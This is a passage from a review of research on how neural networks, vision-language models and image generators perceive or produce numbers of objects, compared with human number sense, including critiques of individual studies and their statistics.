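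Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, found a clearer case of networks responding to something other than number. They trained four kinds of network to label pictures of one or two circles "few" and pictures of six or seven "many". The best of them made almost no errors on new pictures in the same style. But networks trained on circles with a constant total circumference sometimes labelled small sets "many" and large sets "few" when tested on other styles.

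Total white area would explain the reversal. If $n$ circles share a fixed total circumference, each radius is proportional to $1/n$. The total area is proportional to $n$ times the radius squared, and so to $1/n$. Seven circles have a seventh of the white area of one. A network that learned to label dark pictures "many" would give the wrong answer wherever more circles mean more white. Training on five styles at once improved transfer to a sixth, but the networks still failed on outlined circles of constant total circumference.

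### Tuned units and the performance of the whole network

A network might contain number-tuned units without using them. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Menon and colleagues tested this by retraining an object-recognition network to report the number of objects. Accuracy was still 99.7% after they removed the units that had been number-sensitive before retraining and had kept their preferred number. It was 25% when they kept only those units. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI summarised the study as showing that the spontaneous number units did not help the network learn the task.

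In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Brandes, Groot and Alhama tested whether the earlier networks had failed because dots look nothing like the photographs used to train them. They trained three versions of a network on rendered images of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. One learned to classify the objects, one to identify how many there were, and one to do both.

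Only the two versions trained on number classified number well. On familiar objects, the number-only version had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.64, and the combined version 0.69. Both did worse on objects that were not in the training data. New number classifiers trained on each layer of the object-only version all performed poorly.

Yet very few units in any version were number-selective by the usual test: 147 of 37,632 in the object-only version, 71 in the combined one and 19 in the number-only one. The 19 units in the number-only version all responded most to 28 or 30 objects, so they could have done little to distinguish 4 objects from 10. With 16,000 test images, the test excludes units that respond even slightly to other properties, so these counts probably underestimate how many units respond to number. But they show that a network can classify number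 without relying on units that pass the test. The information is more likely spread over many units, each of which also responds to other things.

Object training may still provide some information about number. Brandes and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, who decoded number from an object-trained network, and did so better without the number-selective units. That study used six widely spaced numbers, while the 2025 networks had to separate 16 closely spaced ones. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* also reports that groups of units in an object-trained AlexNet encode number, in contrast to an untrained network. These results suggest that learning to recognise objects gives a network coarse information about how many there are, but not enough to name the number.

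### Counting unfamiliar objects with two streams

In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024) tried to improve counting of new objects by changing the network's structure. They trained networks to name the number of letters in a picture, from one to five, using B, C, D and E, and tested them on F, G, H and J. An ordinary network that processed the whole picture at once was 99.9% accurate on the familiar letters. Its accuracy fell to 81.6% when only the brightness was new, and to 63.0% when both the letters and their brightness were new. When the pictures could also contain up to two A's that it had to ignore, accuracy on new letters and brightness was 25.5%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

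Their own model takes in the picture through a series of glimpses, as a person does by moving their eyes. One stream processes what each glimpse contains, and the other supplies its position. A recurrent layer, which carries information over from one glimpse to the next, combines the two. The model then builds a map of where the letters are and derives the number from it.

Both streams are necessary. Three glimpses of identical letters could mean three letters, or two letters with a return to the first, and position distinguishes these cases. But position alone is not enough, because a glimpse can land between two letters and take in both.

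The model was right 97.1% of the time on new letters and brightness levels, and 95.5% when there could also be A's to ignore. With no A's, accuracy fell to 48.0% without the position stream and to 80.4% without the contents stream. Some of the model's advantage came from learning to draw the map. An ordinary network with the same map training reached 90.7% with no A's, but only 33.6% with them. The two streams therefore matter most when the network has to ignore some of the objects.

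The units in the recurrent layer had preferred numbers, and a normal curve fitted their tuning curves better on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. But this network learned to count exactly, with 99% accuracy on new pictures of the kind it was trained on, so log-symmetric tuning is not a sign that a network estimates number rather than counting.

Thompson and colleagues also compared the model with people. Like children, and unlike the ordinary network, it learned to name small sets before larger ones. They had 24 adults count letters with their gaze either free or fixed on the centre of the screen. Fixing the gaze lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when there were distracting letters and by a non-significant 3.3 points when there were none. The model showed the same pattern, as long as it still received the positions to which attention would have moved.

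The researchers did not design the model to estimate large sets, and they leave open whether it would show scalar variability. The model also does not explain why people identify quantities of one, two and three equally fast, because it works through a picture one glimpse at a time.

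## Vision-language models naming the number of objects in a picture

Researchers can test VLMs for two features of human number perception by asking them how many objects a picture shows. People name small numbers exactly, and their errors on larger numbers grow in proportion to the number of objects. The better models tested between 2024 and 2026 named small sets almost perfectly and became unreliable somewhere after five or six objects. There is much less evidence that their errors grow proportionally.

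### Accuracy up to ten objects

In 2024, Testolin and colleagues gave four VLMs pictures of 1 to 10 objects and asked how many there were. The objects were apples, people, butterflies, coloured dots or the clip-art shapes of "fast cards", which resemble cards that psychologists use to test young children. Each model got 50 pictures for every combination of number and kind of object. Most pictures showed objects of varying size at random positions on a white background, without overlap. The researchers tried three wordings of the question on each model and kept the one that gave the smallest errors. As a control, they also asked what the apple pictures showed. Every model answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time, so the mistakes about number did not come from failing to recognise the objects.

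The 2025 version of the study added LLaVA, an open model, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

| Model | Parameters | Exact answers, 2024 | Exact answers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 0.09 billion | 28.0% | 28% |
| BLIP-2 | 4 billion | 29.6% | 29% |
| LLaVA | 34 billion | not tested | 37% |
| Gemini Pro | undisclosed | 70.6% | 60% |
| GPT-4V | undisclosed | 73.9% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, small | 7 billion | not tested | 82% |
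| Qwen2.5-VL, large | 72 billion | not tested | 89% |

ViLT and BLIP-2 made mistakes even with one or two objects, so they had no range of small numbers that they named exactly. They often defaulted to particular answers, such as 4 or 6. ViLT's patterns of answers for two kinds of object could be almost unrelated, with a lowest correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4V.

The ideal human observer in the 2025 version would name the exact number in about 62% of these pictures. Gemini was close to that at 60%, while GPT-4V and both Qwen models did better than a person could at a glance but worse than a person with time to count.

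This also affects the correlation with the ideal observer, which Testolin and colleagues use to measure how human-like a model is. A system that counted perfectly would score only about 0.8, because the observer makes errors. Gemini scored 0.93, and the more accurate large Qwen model scored 0.89.

### Why no child is a six-knower

Testolin's group also graded the models on a scale from research on how children learn to count. A "one-knower" is a child who reliably hands over one toy when asked for one, but not the right number when asked for more. Children then become two-knowers, three-knowers and sometimes four-knowers. After that, they understand how counting works and can produce any number they can count to.

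A model was classed as an $n$-knower if it answered $n$ at least 67% of the time when there were $n$ objects, and much less often when there were not. ViLT and BLIP-2 were one-knowers, a level typical of children under three. GPT-4V and Gemini were six-knowers in the 2024 version.

No child goes through a stage of reliably producing six objects but not seven. Six objects are too many to recognise exactly at a glance, so a child who reliably produces six must be counting, and counting works just as well for seven. A model that is reliable at six but not at seven must be doing something other than counting.

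GPT-4V might be estimating more precisely than people do. An estimator that follows Weber's law with a CV of 0.08, about half the human value, would name six objects correctly 70% of the time and seven 63% of the time, so it would count as a six-knower without any special mechanism for small sets. Its accuracy over 1 to 10 would be 75%, close to GPT-4V's 73.9%. But it would also get four objects wrong 12% of the time, whereas GPT-4V and Gemini often made no errors up to four. The models therefore seem to have a small exact range followed by fairly precise estimation, although a single estimator with other quirks remains possible.

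The 2025 version calls GPT-4V, Gemini and both Qwen models four-knowers and concludes that they cannot count at all, but it lists only levels one to four. "Four-knower" is a poor description of the large Qwen model, which was correct 89% of the time overall. Even if it made no mistakes up to four, it must have named 5 to 10 objects correctly about 80% of the time, whereas the ideal observer would be correct 36% of the time on those numbers.

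### Do the errors grow in proportion?

In the 2024 version, the researchers ran the slope test (1 for proportional error, one half for independent misses) separately for each model and kind of object:

| Model | Apples | People | Butterflies | Dots | Fast cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | no fit | 1.11 | 1.14 | no fit | 1.37* |
| BLIP-2 | no fit | no fit | no fit | no fit | no fit |
| GPT-4V | no fit | 0.98 | 1.07 | 0.73* | 1.23 |
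| Gemini | no fit | 0.62* | no fit | no fit | no fit |

An asterisk marks a slope significantly different from 1. "No fit" means that the regression of the spread on the mean was not significant.

Testolin's group concluded that only GPT-4V, of the four VLMs, mostly showed scalar variability, but the table is weaker evidence for this than their conclusion suggests. ViLT passes the test for scalar variability with people and butterflies even though it usually named the wrong number, so a model can pass without a good sense of number. GPT-4V fails with dots, where its slope is 0.73, but some human observers have similar slopes.

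Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, tested larger numbers by showing Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, black dots on a white background and asking for only the number. It was right 73% of the time for 1 to 10 dots, 35% for 11 to 20 and 10% for 21 to 30. Its root-mean-square errors for the same ranges were 0.66, 1.25 and 3.02 dots.

These errors can be compared with the two patterns:

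| Growth in typical error | Proportional error | Independent errors | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1–10 to 11–20 dots | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| From 11–20 to 21–30 dots | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold |

At first the model's errors grew more slowly than Weber's law predicts, and then they grew faster. They stayed at roughly a tenth of the number throughout, so the model was about as precise as a person or better. But the measure combines random spread with any consistent undercounting, and undercounting that began above twenty would explain the later, faster growth. The results do not show that the errors are proportional to the number, though they come close.

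### Which numbers a model accepts

Che and colleagues also measured a model's uncertainty about a single picture. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the picture contained $K$ objects of some kind, yes or no, for every $K$ from 0 to 100. The model's "yes" answers formed a band of numbers, which was narrow and stable for a few umbrellas in plain view, but wide and irregular at the edges for harder scenes. For crowds of people or flocks of pigeons, they replaced $K$ with phrases such as "tens of" or "hundreds of", and the model still got the order of magnitude right.

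This avoids a problem with most tests of networks, where the spread in the answers comes from differences between pictures. Che and colleagues take the bands as evidence of subitizing and estimation similar to those of people. But the hard scenes were also more crowded, blurred or partly hidden, so the wider band may not be due to number alone. Repeating the test on plain dots would show whether the band's width grows in proportion to the number of dots.

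The researchers then used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map of the model's activations for pictures of dots. Pictures with one, two, three and four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots overlapped increasingly. The researchers see this as the internal basis of subitizing. But a scale that followed Weber's law from one upward would also separate small numbers best. The map would support a distinct small range only if it showed an abrupt change between four and five, and t-SNE does not preserve distances well enough to establish one.

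### Comparing models with people

*VisNumBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 VLMs with people on about 1,900 multiple-choice questions about quantities, lengths, angles and other magnitudes. A quantity question might ask for a reasonable estimate of the number of cubes in a figure. On computer-generated pictures, people were right 96% of the time and the best model 58%, where guessing would give about 25%. On real photographs and similar images, people were right 98% of the time and the best model 84%, where guessing would give about 28%.

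The gap is large, but it does not show that people have a better number sense. Unless a time limit or a mask stops them, people can count, or count part of the picture and multiply. Scores also depend on the wrong options, which were easy to confuse with the right answer in the test by Weng and colleagues but widely spaced in the test by Fu and colleagues. The human scores come from 50 questions for each kind of picture, so 96% means two wrong answers.

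A test closer to a child's counting task gave a similar result. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count between 1 and 12 objects, in a task adapted from a set of tests that the US National Institutes of Health released for infants and toddlers. Adults were right 99.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 39.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

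GPT-4o rarely gave the right number for pictures of more than five objects. A much smaller model did better than GPT-4o from six objects upward, so model size does not explain this limit. Wang and colleagues had trained the smaller model from scratch on video from cameras worn by three infants, and then on practice questions that included 13,700 counting examples. It scored 47.3% overall. Practice can partly overcome whatever makes larger numbers hard for a VLM.

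### The binding problem

One explanation for why models name only small numbers of objects exactly is that the features of different objects interfere when a model processes them together. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, base this explanation on the binding problem, the question in psychology and neuroscience of how the brain keeps track of which features belong to which object.

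Suppose a system represents a red triangle by activating one feature for "red" and another for "triangle". This is efficient because the same features can help describe a red square or a green triangle. But a picture of a red triangle and a green square activates all four features, and those features alone don't show which shape is red. People avoid such mix-ups by attending to one object at a time. When they have too little time, they sometimes report a red square in a picture that contains only a green square and a red circle. A separate feature for every combination would also prevent mix-ups, but it would require a vast number of features and make it harder to apply what the system has learned about red triangles to other red things.

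Campbell and colleagues first tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on visual search, where the models had to say whether a picture contained a particular object among 4 to 50 others. The models were always right when looking for a green circle among red circles, however many circles there were. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, where no single feature identifies the target, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number increased. Similarly, people's search times hardly change with the number of objects in the first task but increase with every added object in the second.

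Campbell and colleagues tested counting with pictures of 1 to 20 objects. The models' accuracy was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply from six. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worst when all objects were identical, and in between when only colour or only shape varied. Campbell and colleagues attribute this effect of variety to interference between objects that share features, which is greatest when the objects are identical.

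In a third experiment, the models had to list the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 items. The researchers counted the sets of three objects in each scene that could lead to mix-ups. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might wrongly report a yellow X. Scenes with more such triplets produced more errors, even when the number of objects was the same. In a visual analogy task, showing each pair of objects in a separate image improved most scores that were not already perfect. GPT-4V, for example, identified all the features in 85% of the problems when everything was in one image, and in 100% when the pairs were in separate images.

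The search and listing results are good evidence that VLMs mix up features, but weaker evidence that this causes counting errors. Mixing the features of identical black dots cannot create a false combination, because a black dot given another dot's colour is still black. In such a picture, the interference would have to involve location, so that the model merges two dots or loses one. That is plausible, but the other experiments did not test it.

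The wording of the counting question is another concern, because Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe each object before giving the total. It is easier to tell which objects are already on a list such as "a red circle, a blue square, a green star" than on a list of twelve red circles. Varied objects might therefore have helped the models keep track of their lists, rather than reducing interference in the processing of the picture. The instruction also makes the comparison with people less direct, because people have no trouble counting past five when they may list the objects one by one.

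Che and colleagues asked for the number alone, and their results point the other way for two of three models:

| Model | Identical black dots | Polygons of varied shape and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24% | 33% |

This does not refute Campbell's account either. The dots lay on a grid that kept them apart, while the polygons were larger and were placed at random, so some may have touched or overlapped.

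### Small numbers in the training data

A rival explanation is that VLMs learn small numbers well because small numbers appear far more often in their training data. Testolin's group checked this in two training datasets of captioned pictures, one with about 3 million picture-caption pairs and the other with 400 million. They searched the captions for a number followed by a noun, such as "3 tall trees", and left out measurements, dates and product names. If a caption mentioned several kinds of object, they added the numbers. In both datasets, frequency fell as a power of the number, so large numbers were rare.

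Some captions also gave a number that did not match the picture. The count covers only numbers people chose to write down. A photograph of a crowd usually has no number in its caption, so a model may be trained on many pictures of large sets without learning which numbers describe them.

Testolin's group cites evidence that a model's performance on a concept improves linearly as the concept becomes exponentially more common in its training data. If the frequency of the number $n$ is proportional to $n^{-a}$, its logarithm is $-a\ln n$, so the frequency account predicts that accuracy falls by the same amount each time the number doubles, such as from 1 to 2 objects or from 5 to 10. Campbell and colleagues instead found near-perfect accuracy up to five and then a sharp fall.

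That counts against frequency alone, but not against frequency combined with limited capacity. In the model by Cheyette's group, that combination produces an exact range followed by a break.

The frequency of numbers in the captions also doesn't explain why ViLT and BLIP-2 made mistakes with one or two objects, the most common numbers, or why they favoured 4 and 6. Testolin's group suggests that particular arrangements of four or six objects may be overrepresented in the models' training data.

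### Observations that separate the two accounts

If features interfere, changing the objects while keeping their number fixed should affect accuracy, but it should make little difference if the only problem is that larger numbers are rare. Campbell's counting experiment supports interference, while the results of Che's group do not, and both comparisons are confounded.

If the other account is right and the problem is that some numbers are rare in the training data, training on every number equally often should help. Che and colleagues trained three VLMs on 8,000 simple pictures with equal shares of each number from 1 to 10. Accuracy on new pictures of dots rose from 76% to 89% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 73% to 95% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 24% to 75% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The procedure also directed the models' attention towards the objects, so the balanced numbers may not explain all of the improvement.

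Qwen3-VL-8B also improved on numbers outside this training, from 35% to 48% on 11 to 20 dots and from 10% to 18% on 21 to 30. If its only problem had been too few examples of each number, practice with seven dots should not have helped it name seventeen. It seems to have learned something more general, perhaps how to keep the dots distinct from one another.

Campbell and colleagues expect such training to make models worse at generalising. In their view, models mix up features because they build objects out of reusable parts, and training would remove the mix-ups by making models give up those parts. Che and colleagues found no sign of this. Their models improved by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points on average on general tests of visual reasoning. However, those tests do not specifically measure how well a model handles new combinations of familiar features, and the models still made many errors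 with more than ten objects.

A more decisive experiment would show models identical and varied objects, matched in size and position, and ask for the number without a description. It would test the models before and after training them on equally many examples of each set size. If interference sets the limit, varied objects should keep their advantage after training. If the limit instead comes from larger sets being rare in the training data, the break after five or six should disappear for both kinds of picture.

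## Whether number is kept apart from size, spacing and kind of object

A model can name the number of objects in a picture correctly without responding to number, by using their area, density or spread instead. Experimenters cannot remove all these cues at once. If $N$ items fill a region of area $F$ with density $D$, and each item has a surface $s$, then

$$N = F \times D = \frac{\text{total surface}}{s}$$

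Going from 12 dots to 24 requires enlarging the region, packing the dots more densely, or both. It also requires doubling the dots' total area or shrinking each dot. Experimenters can at best vary these properties separately from number and measure how much each one affects the answers.

### How well people separate number from size and spacing

Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2016), in *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in humans*, showed people three clouds of dots for a quarter of a second and asked which was the odd one out. The odd cloud differed in area, density or both, but people were not told what would change. They were most sensitive to changes in number. When area grew and density fell so that number stayed the same, the change had to be about four times as large for people to notice it. With 128 dots, it had to be less than twice as large. Only two people took part in this experiment.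 In a second experiment, seven people judged area, density or number on request. Number influenced their judgments even when they were asked about area or density. Area slightly influenced their judgments of number, so clouds that covered more space seemed to have more dots.

A larger experiment found that such biases are common. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020), 40 people chose which of two pictures had more dots, while number, dot size and spacing varied independently. They were right 83% of the time, and number had by far the largest influence on their choices, but all but five showed some bias from size or spacing. *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation* (Gebuis and Reynvoet, 2012) found that visual properties also affect people's estimates of the number of items in a single set, even when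 no one property indicates the number.

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues gave the same comparisons to 144 small networks. The networks had learned to reconstruct dot pictures without labels, and a final classifier was trained to pick the larger number. The researchers summarised each participant's or network's choices as a direction in the space of picture properties. An angle of 0° between this direction and a property's direction would mean that the choices depended on that property alone.

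| | Angle to number | Angle to total perimeter of the dots |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass through the training pictures | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

Early in training, the networks judged mainly by the total length of the dots' edges. Later they judged mainly by number, with less bias than the adults. They may have been less biased partly because the classifier was trained on number, but that cannot explain the change during training, because the classifier was the same at both stages. Children's judgments also depend more on number as they grow up.

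### Whether people see number or infer it

Psychologists disagree about what these biases mean. Some hold the direct view that the visual system has a mechanism for number itself, which other cues disturb a little. Others, including Leibovich, Katzin and Harel (2016) in *From "sense of number" to "sense of magnitude"*, think a sense of continuous magnitudes, such as area and density, is more basic.

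The indirect view has two versions. In one, people judge number from a cue that usually correlates with it, such as total surface, and make errors when it doesn't. In the other, they multiply density by area. Negen (2025), in *Number blindness in human vision*, points out that this is a valid way to calculate number, so people using it would pass any test in which the usual cues mislead.

Precision offers a way to test the multiplication account. If the errors in area and density are independent, they add up in the product:

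$$w_N \approx \sqrt{w_F^2 + w_D^2}$$

Here $w_N$, $w_F$ and $w_D$ are the Weber fractions for number, area and density. Number derived in this way cannot be more precise than area or density. But in sparse displays, Cicchini and colleagues found that thresholds for number were less than a quarter of those for density and area. In the densest displays, the thresholds were close to the prediction, which suggests that people use density and area when the dots merge into a texture.

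Negen reached the opposite conclusion for sparse displays. In one experiment, 82 people chose the larger of two squares. In some trials the squares contained dots, and the larger square always had proportionally more of them. Participants were told this and received feedback. If number were an independent signal, the dots should have improved their choices and lowered the average Weber fraction for area from 0.074 to about 0.061, but it was 0.083 with the dots. A second experiment with 122 people gave the same result.

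Negen argues that people did not simply ignore the dots when asked about area, because brightness affected their choices, which were better when the larger square also had a greater share of white dots. Another possible reason the two studies disagree is that Negen's squares had visible edges, so people could judge their area precisely. Cicchini's clouds had no edges, so people had to infer the area from the dots.

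Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Area, not number, dominates estimates of visual quantities*, argue that many earlier experiments controlled the wrong kind of area. In their account, people perceive area roughly by adding an object's height and width instead of multiplying them. A 10-by-10 square and a 5-by-20 rectangle both have an area of 100, but their sums are 20 and 25, so the rectangle looks larger. When two sets had the same number of discs, people tended to see the one with the larger sum as more numerous. But sets with more discs and the same sum looked slightly smaller in area, not larger. For discs, this sum is proportional to the total perimeter, which was also the closest rival to number in the work by Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues.

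Adaptation, the other main evidence for the direct view, is also disputed. Frank Durgin objected in 2008 that people might adapt to the density of a texture instead of to number. Anobile, Cicchini and Burr (2015), in *Number As a Primary Perceptual Attribute*, answer with an experiment that had no texture to adapt to. People watched a series of flashes at one spot and then judged a cloud of dots. Slow flashes raised the apparent number of dots and fast ones lowered it, by about 30%.

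Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024) doubt in *Number adaptation* that number adaptation exists. They propose an "old news" explanation, in which the visual system discounts dots that repeat what it has just seen. This could make a set look smaller after a large one, but it is harder to see how it could make one look larger after a small one. Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2025) replied that number adaptation exists even though nobody fully understands it. *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025) reports new experiments that support some of the critics' predictions, but it questions whether the discounting applies to specific dots. The critics have since replied in *Seven reasons to (still) doubt the existence of number adaptation*. Burr (2026) still concludes in *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* that people perceive number directly.

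### What NumerosityVLM controlled

*NumerosityVLM* tests how far VLMs separate number from other properties. Its 10,800 computer-generated pictures show apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background, with no overlap. There are twelve numbers from 1 to 100, and 50 pictures for every combination of number, kind of object and condition. The six conditions are:

- **Baseline:** area and spread vary naturally with number.
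- **Size control:** the objects' size varies while the total area they occupy stays fixed.
- **Spacing control:** the arrangement varies while the spatial extent of the set stays fixed.
- **No texture:** coloured silhouettes replace the objects.
- **No shape:** coloured circles replace the objects.
- **No colour:** the circles are grey.

Fu and colleagues tested seven open models without any training on the task. Overall accuracy ranged from 15.56% to 83.97%, compared with 8.3% for guessing among the twelve options. LLaVA-OneVision, the larger InternVL3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL did better than a small InternVL3, LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture and a caption match.

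Fixing the spatial extent made no significant difference to either group. Fixing the total area raised the weaker models' accuracy by 12 percentage points, though it should have lowered their accuracy if they had judged number by total area. The gain is not evidence that these models perceive number, because other cues remain. When the total area is fixed, the size of each object indicates the number, and the total length of the objects' edges still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. Small sets also consist of large objects, which a weak model may find easier to see.

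In an analysis of variance, differences between models accounted for most of the explained variance in performance. Partial omega squared, which estimates the share of variance a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.325 for the model, 0.005 for the condition and 0.001 for the kind of object. But the figure for the model depends on which models the researchers chose. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 84% across the seven models, and the figure would be lower if only the four stronger ones had been tested.

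### What twelve options can reveal about Weber's law

The stronger models were nearly perfect on small sets and much worse on large ones. The last column of this table gives the accuracy expected from an observer who is exact up to four, estimates larger numbers with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 and picks the nearest option.

| Objects | Accuracy, stronger models | Relative error, stronger models | Accuracy, simulated estimator |
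|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 94.94% | 0.02 | 100% |
| 5 to 18 | 85.56% | 0.04 | 80% |
| 29 to 100 | 52.15% | 0.17 | 83% |

The estimator does about equally well on medium and large sets, because its errors and the gaps between the options grow together. The models do not do equally well on both, so proportional error alone cannot explain their results. Above 50, all seven models' answers were also too low on average, and this bias tended to start at larger numbers in the stronger models.

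That finding rests on only two numbers, 74 and 100. Since 100 was the largest option, every wrong answer to a picture of 100 objects had to be too low, while wrong answers at 74 could be too high or too low.

The wide gaps between the options also hide most of the spread in a model's estimates. When a model is wrong, its error is at least the distance to the next option, however close its internal estimate was. The relative error of 0.17 for large sets is about what one would expect if almost all the wrong answers were one option too low. That suggests the models estimated the number approximately, but it cannot be used to measure their CV or to fit the slope of spread against mean.

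### Whether the kind of object matters

The stronger models in *NumerosityVLM* were more accurate with simpler objects. Their accuracy rose to 77.71% when circles replaced the silhouettes, and to 80.92% when the colour was also removed. The weaker models stayed at 17% to 18% in all three conditions, but this is little evidence that appearance did not affect them, because they were close to guessing. In *Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging*, the weaker models' errors also depended on the kind of object.

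Other studies find that appearance matters, though not always in the same direction. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), giving the objects random colours made GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V more accurate and Ernie 4.5 and the large Qwen2.5 model less accurate. Random sizes generally had smaller effects. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports relative errors of 0.22 to 0.36 for multicoloured objects and 0.06 to 0.19 for single-coloured objects. Campbell's group proposed that similar objects interfere with one another, which would explain why varied colours help some models but not why they hurt others. Varied colours or patterns may also make it harder to tell where one object ends and the next begins.

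People's sense of number also depends partly on appearance. Early experiments found that number adaptation was largely independent of the items' shape. But Caponi, Castaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-selective adaptation of numerosity perception*, found that adaptation was weaker, though still robust, when the adapting and test sets differed in colour, luminance or shape.

### Whether language makes number more distinct

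Learning number words might teach a network to treat number as a property separate from area. Rivière, Jones and colleagues compared nine transformer networks in *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?* (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2025). Four had learned to sort pictures into categories, and the other five, all CLIP models, had learned to match pictures with captions.

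The researchers showed each network pairs of pictures with the same or different numbers of white dots or rectangles. They computed the cosine similarity of the network's activations for the two pictures, which is 1 when the activations point in the same direction. If a network represents number, its activations should be more similar for pairs with the same number than for pairs with different numbers. The statistical analysis controlled for differences in total area.

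Both kinds of network were sensitive to number, and more so in later layers. Across all networks, pairs with the same number were 0.016 more similar, and each additional item of difference lowered similarity by about 0.002. Training with captions increased this drop by a small but significant amount, about 0.0008 per item.

The CLIP models were also trained on more data, about 2 billion captioned pictures compared with 14 million pictures for the others. Rivière and colleagues argue that if the amount of data were the cause, the CLIP models should have been more sensitive to area as well. They were not, and with rectangles the networks trained without captions responded more to area. This is some evidence that captions make a network more sensitive to number in particular, since captions often mention how many things there are but rarely how much surface they cover.

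However, the networks trained without captions still learned from human labels, which sorted their pictures into 21,843 categories. The comparison is therefore more between category names and whole captions than between vision with and without language. Rivière and colleagues suggest training otherwise identical networks with and without captions that mention quantities, which would separate the effect of number words from the effects of the data and training method.

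## Image generators asked for a given number of objects

An image generator must make a set of objects from a given number, the reverse of a VLM's task when it names the number of objects in a picture. Image generators do better with small numbers than with large ones. Some still loosely follow the requested number at twenty or twenty-five, while others stop responding to it consistently soon after ten.

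### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to undo noise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, give the formula by which recent models mix a training picture with noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the compressed picture, $\epsilon$ is an array of the same size filled with random numbers, and $t$ runs from 0 (only picture) to 1 (only noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise.

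To make a picture, a program fills an array with random numbers and treats it as a mixture at $t = 1$. The network predicts the direction, and the program takes a small step the opposite way. It usually repeats this a few dozen times, until $t$ reaches 0. The prompt affects the picture only by changing the network's predictions. With most samplers, the same starting noise and prompt give the same picture.

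This procedure does not require the network to count objects. The network revises every part of the picture at each step, and the number of objects depends on how many regions turn into objects. Training penalises errors in the predicted direction, averaged over the picture, and not errors in the number. If a caption mentions two cups and the network's prediction leaves one out, the prediction is wrong about half of the area that cups should cover. With twenty-five cups, leaving one out makes it wrong about only a twenty-fifth of that area. The penalty for being one object off therefore shrinks as the number grows.

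### One to ten objects

In their 2024 study, Testolin and colleagues asked three image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, to produce pictures containing a given number of objects. They asked each generator for 50 pictures for every combination of object type and number from 1 to 10. One researcher counted the objects and another checked the counts. The team discarded pictures in which the number was ambiguous.

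| Model | Exact number | Level on the children's scale | Slope, apples | Slope, people | Slope, butterflies | Slope, dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.3% | two-knower | 1.07 | 0.70* | 1.15 | 0.60* |
| DALL-E 2 | 38.7% | three-knower | 1.53* | no fit | 1.49* | 0.82 |
| DALL-E 3 | 47.7% | four-knower | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

As with the VLMs, a slope of 1 means proportional error, and an asterisk marks a slope significantly different from 1.

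DALL-E 3 came closest to Weber's law, and its result is better evidence than the similar slopes of some VLMs. It made a few errors even with the smallest numbers, so the researchers kept all ten numbers in the regression. Assuming 50 normally distributed counts per number, the 95% interval around the slope is only about ±0.1, compared with about ±0.5 when the regression starts at five. The real uncertainty is larger because counts of one or two objects can't be normally distributed, but four slopes between 0.85 and 1.10 would still be hard to reconcile with square-root noise.

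Proportional error would also produce roughly DALL-E 3's accuracy. An estimator with a CV of 0.18 and no exact range would draw the right number 48% of the time. But when asked for four objects, it would draw exactly four only 51% of the time, and a four-knower like DALL-E 3 must do so at least 67% of the time. DALL-E 3 was therefore more accurate than this estimator at four and less accurate at some other numbers. It may have consistently drawn too many or too few objects for some larger requests, which would lower accuracy without adding spread.

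The errors depended less on the kind of object than in some of the VLMs. The patterns of answers for any two kinds correlated at 0.93 or higher in DALL-E 3, 0.81 or higher in Stable Diffusion and 0.76 or higher in DALL-E 2. When asked for a number of dots, DALL-E 2 also sometimes drew the wrong number and arranged them in the shape of the digit, a mistake that a person with a number sense would not make.

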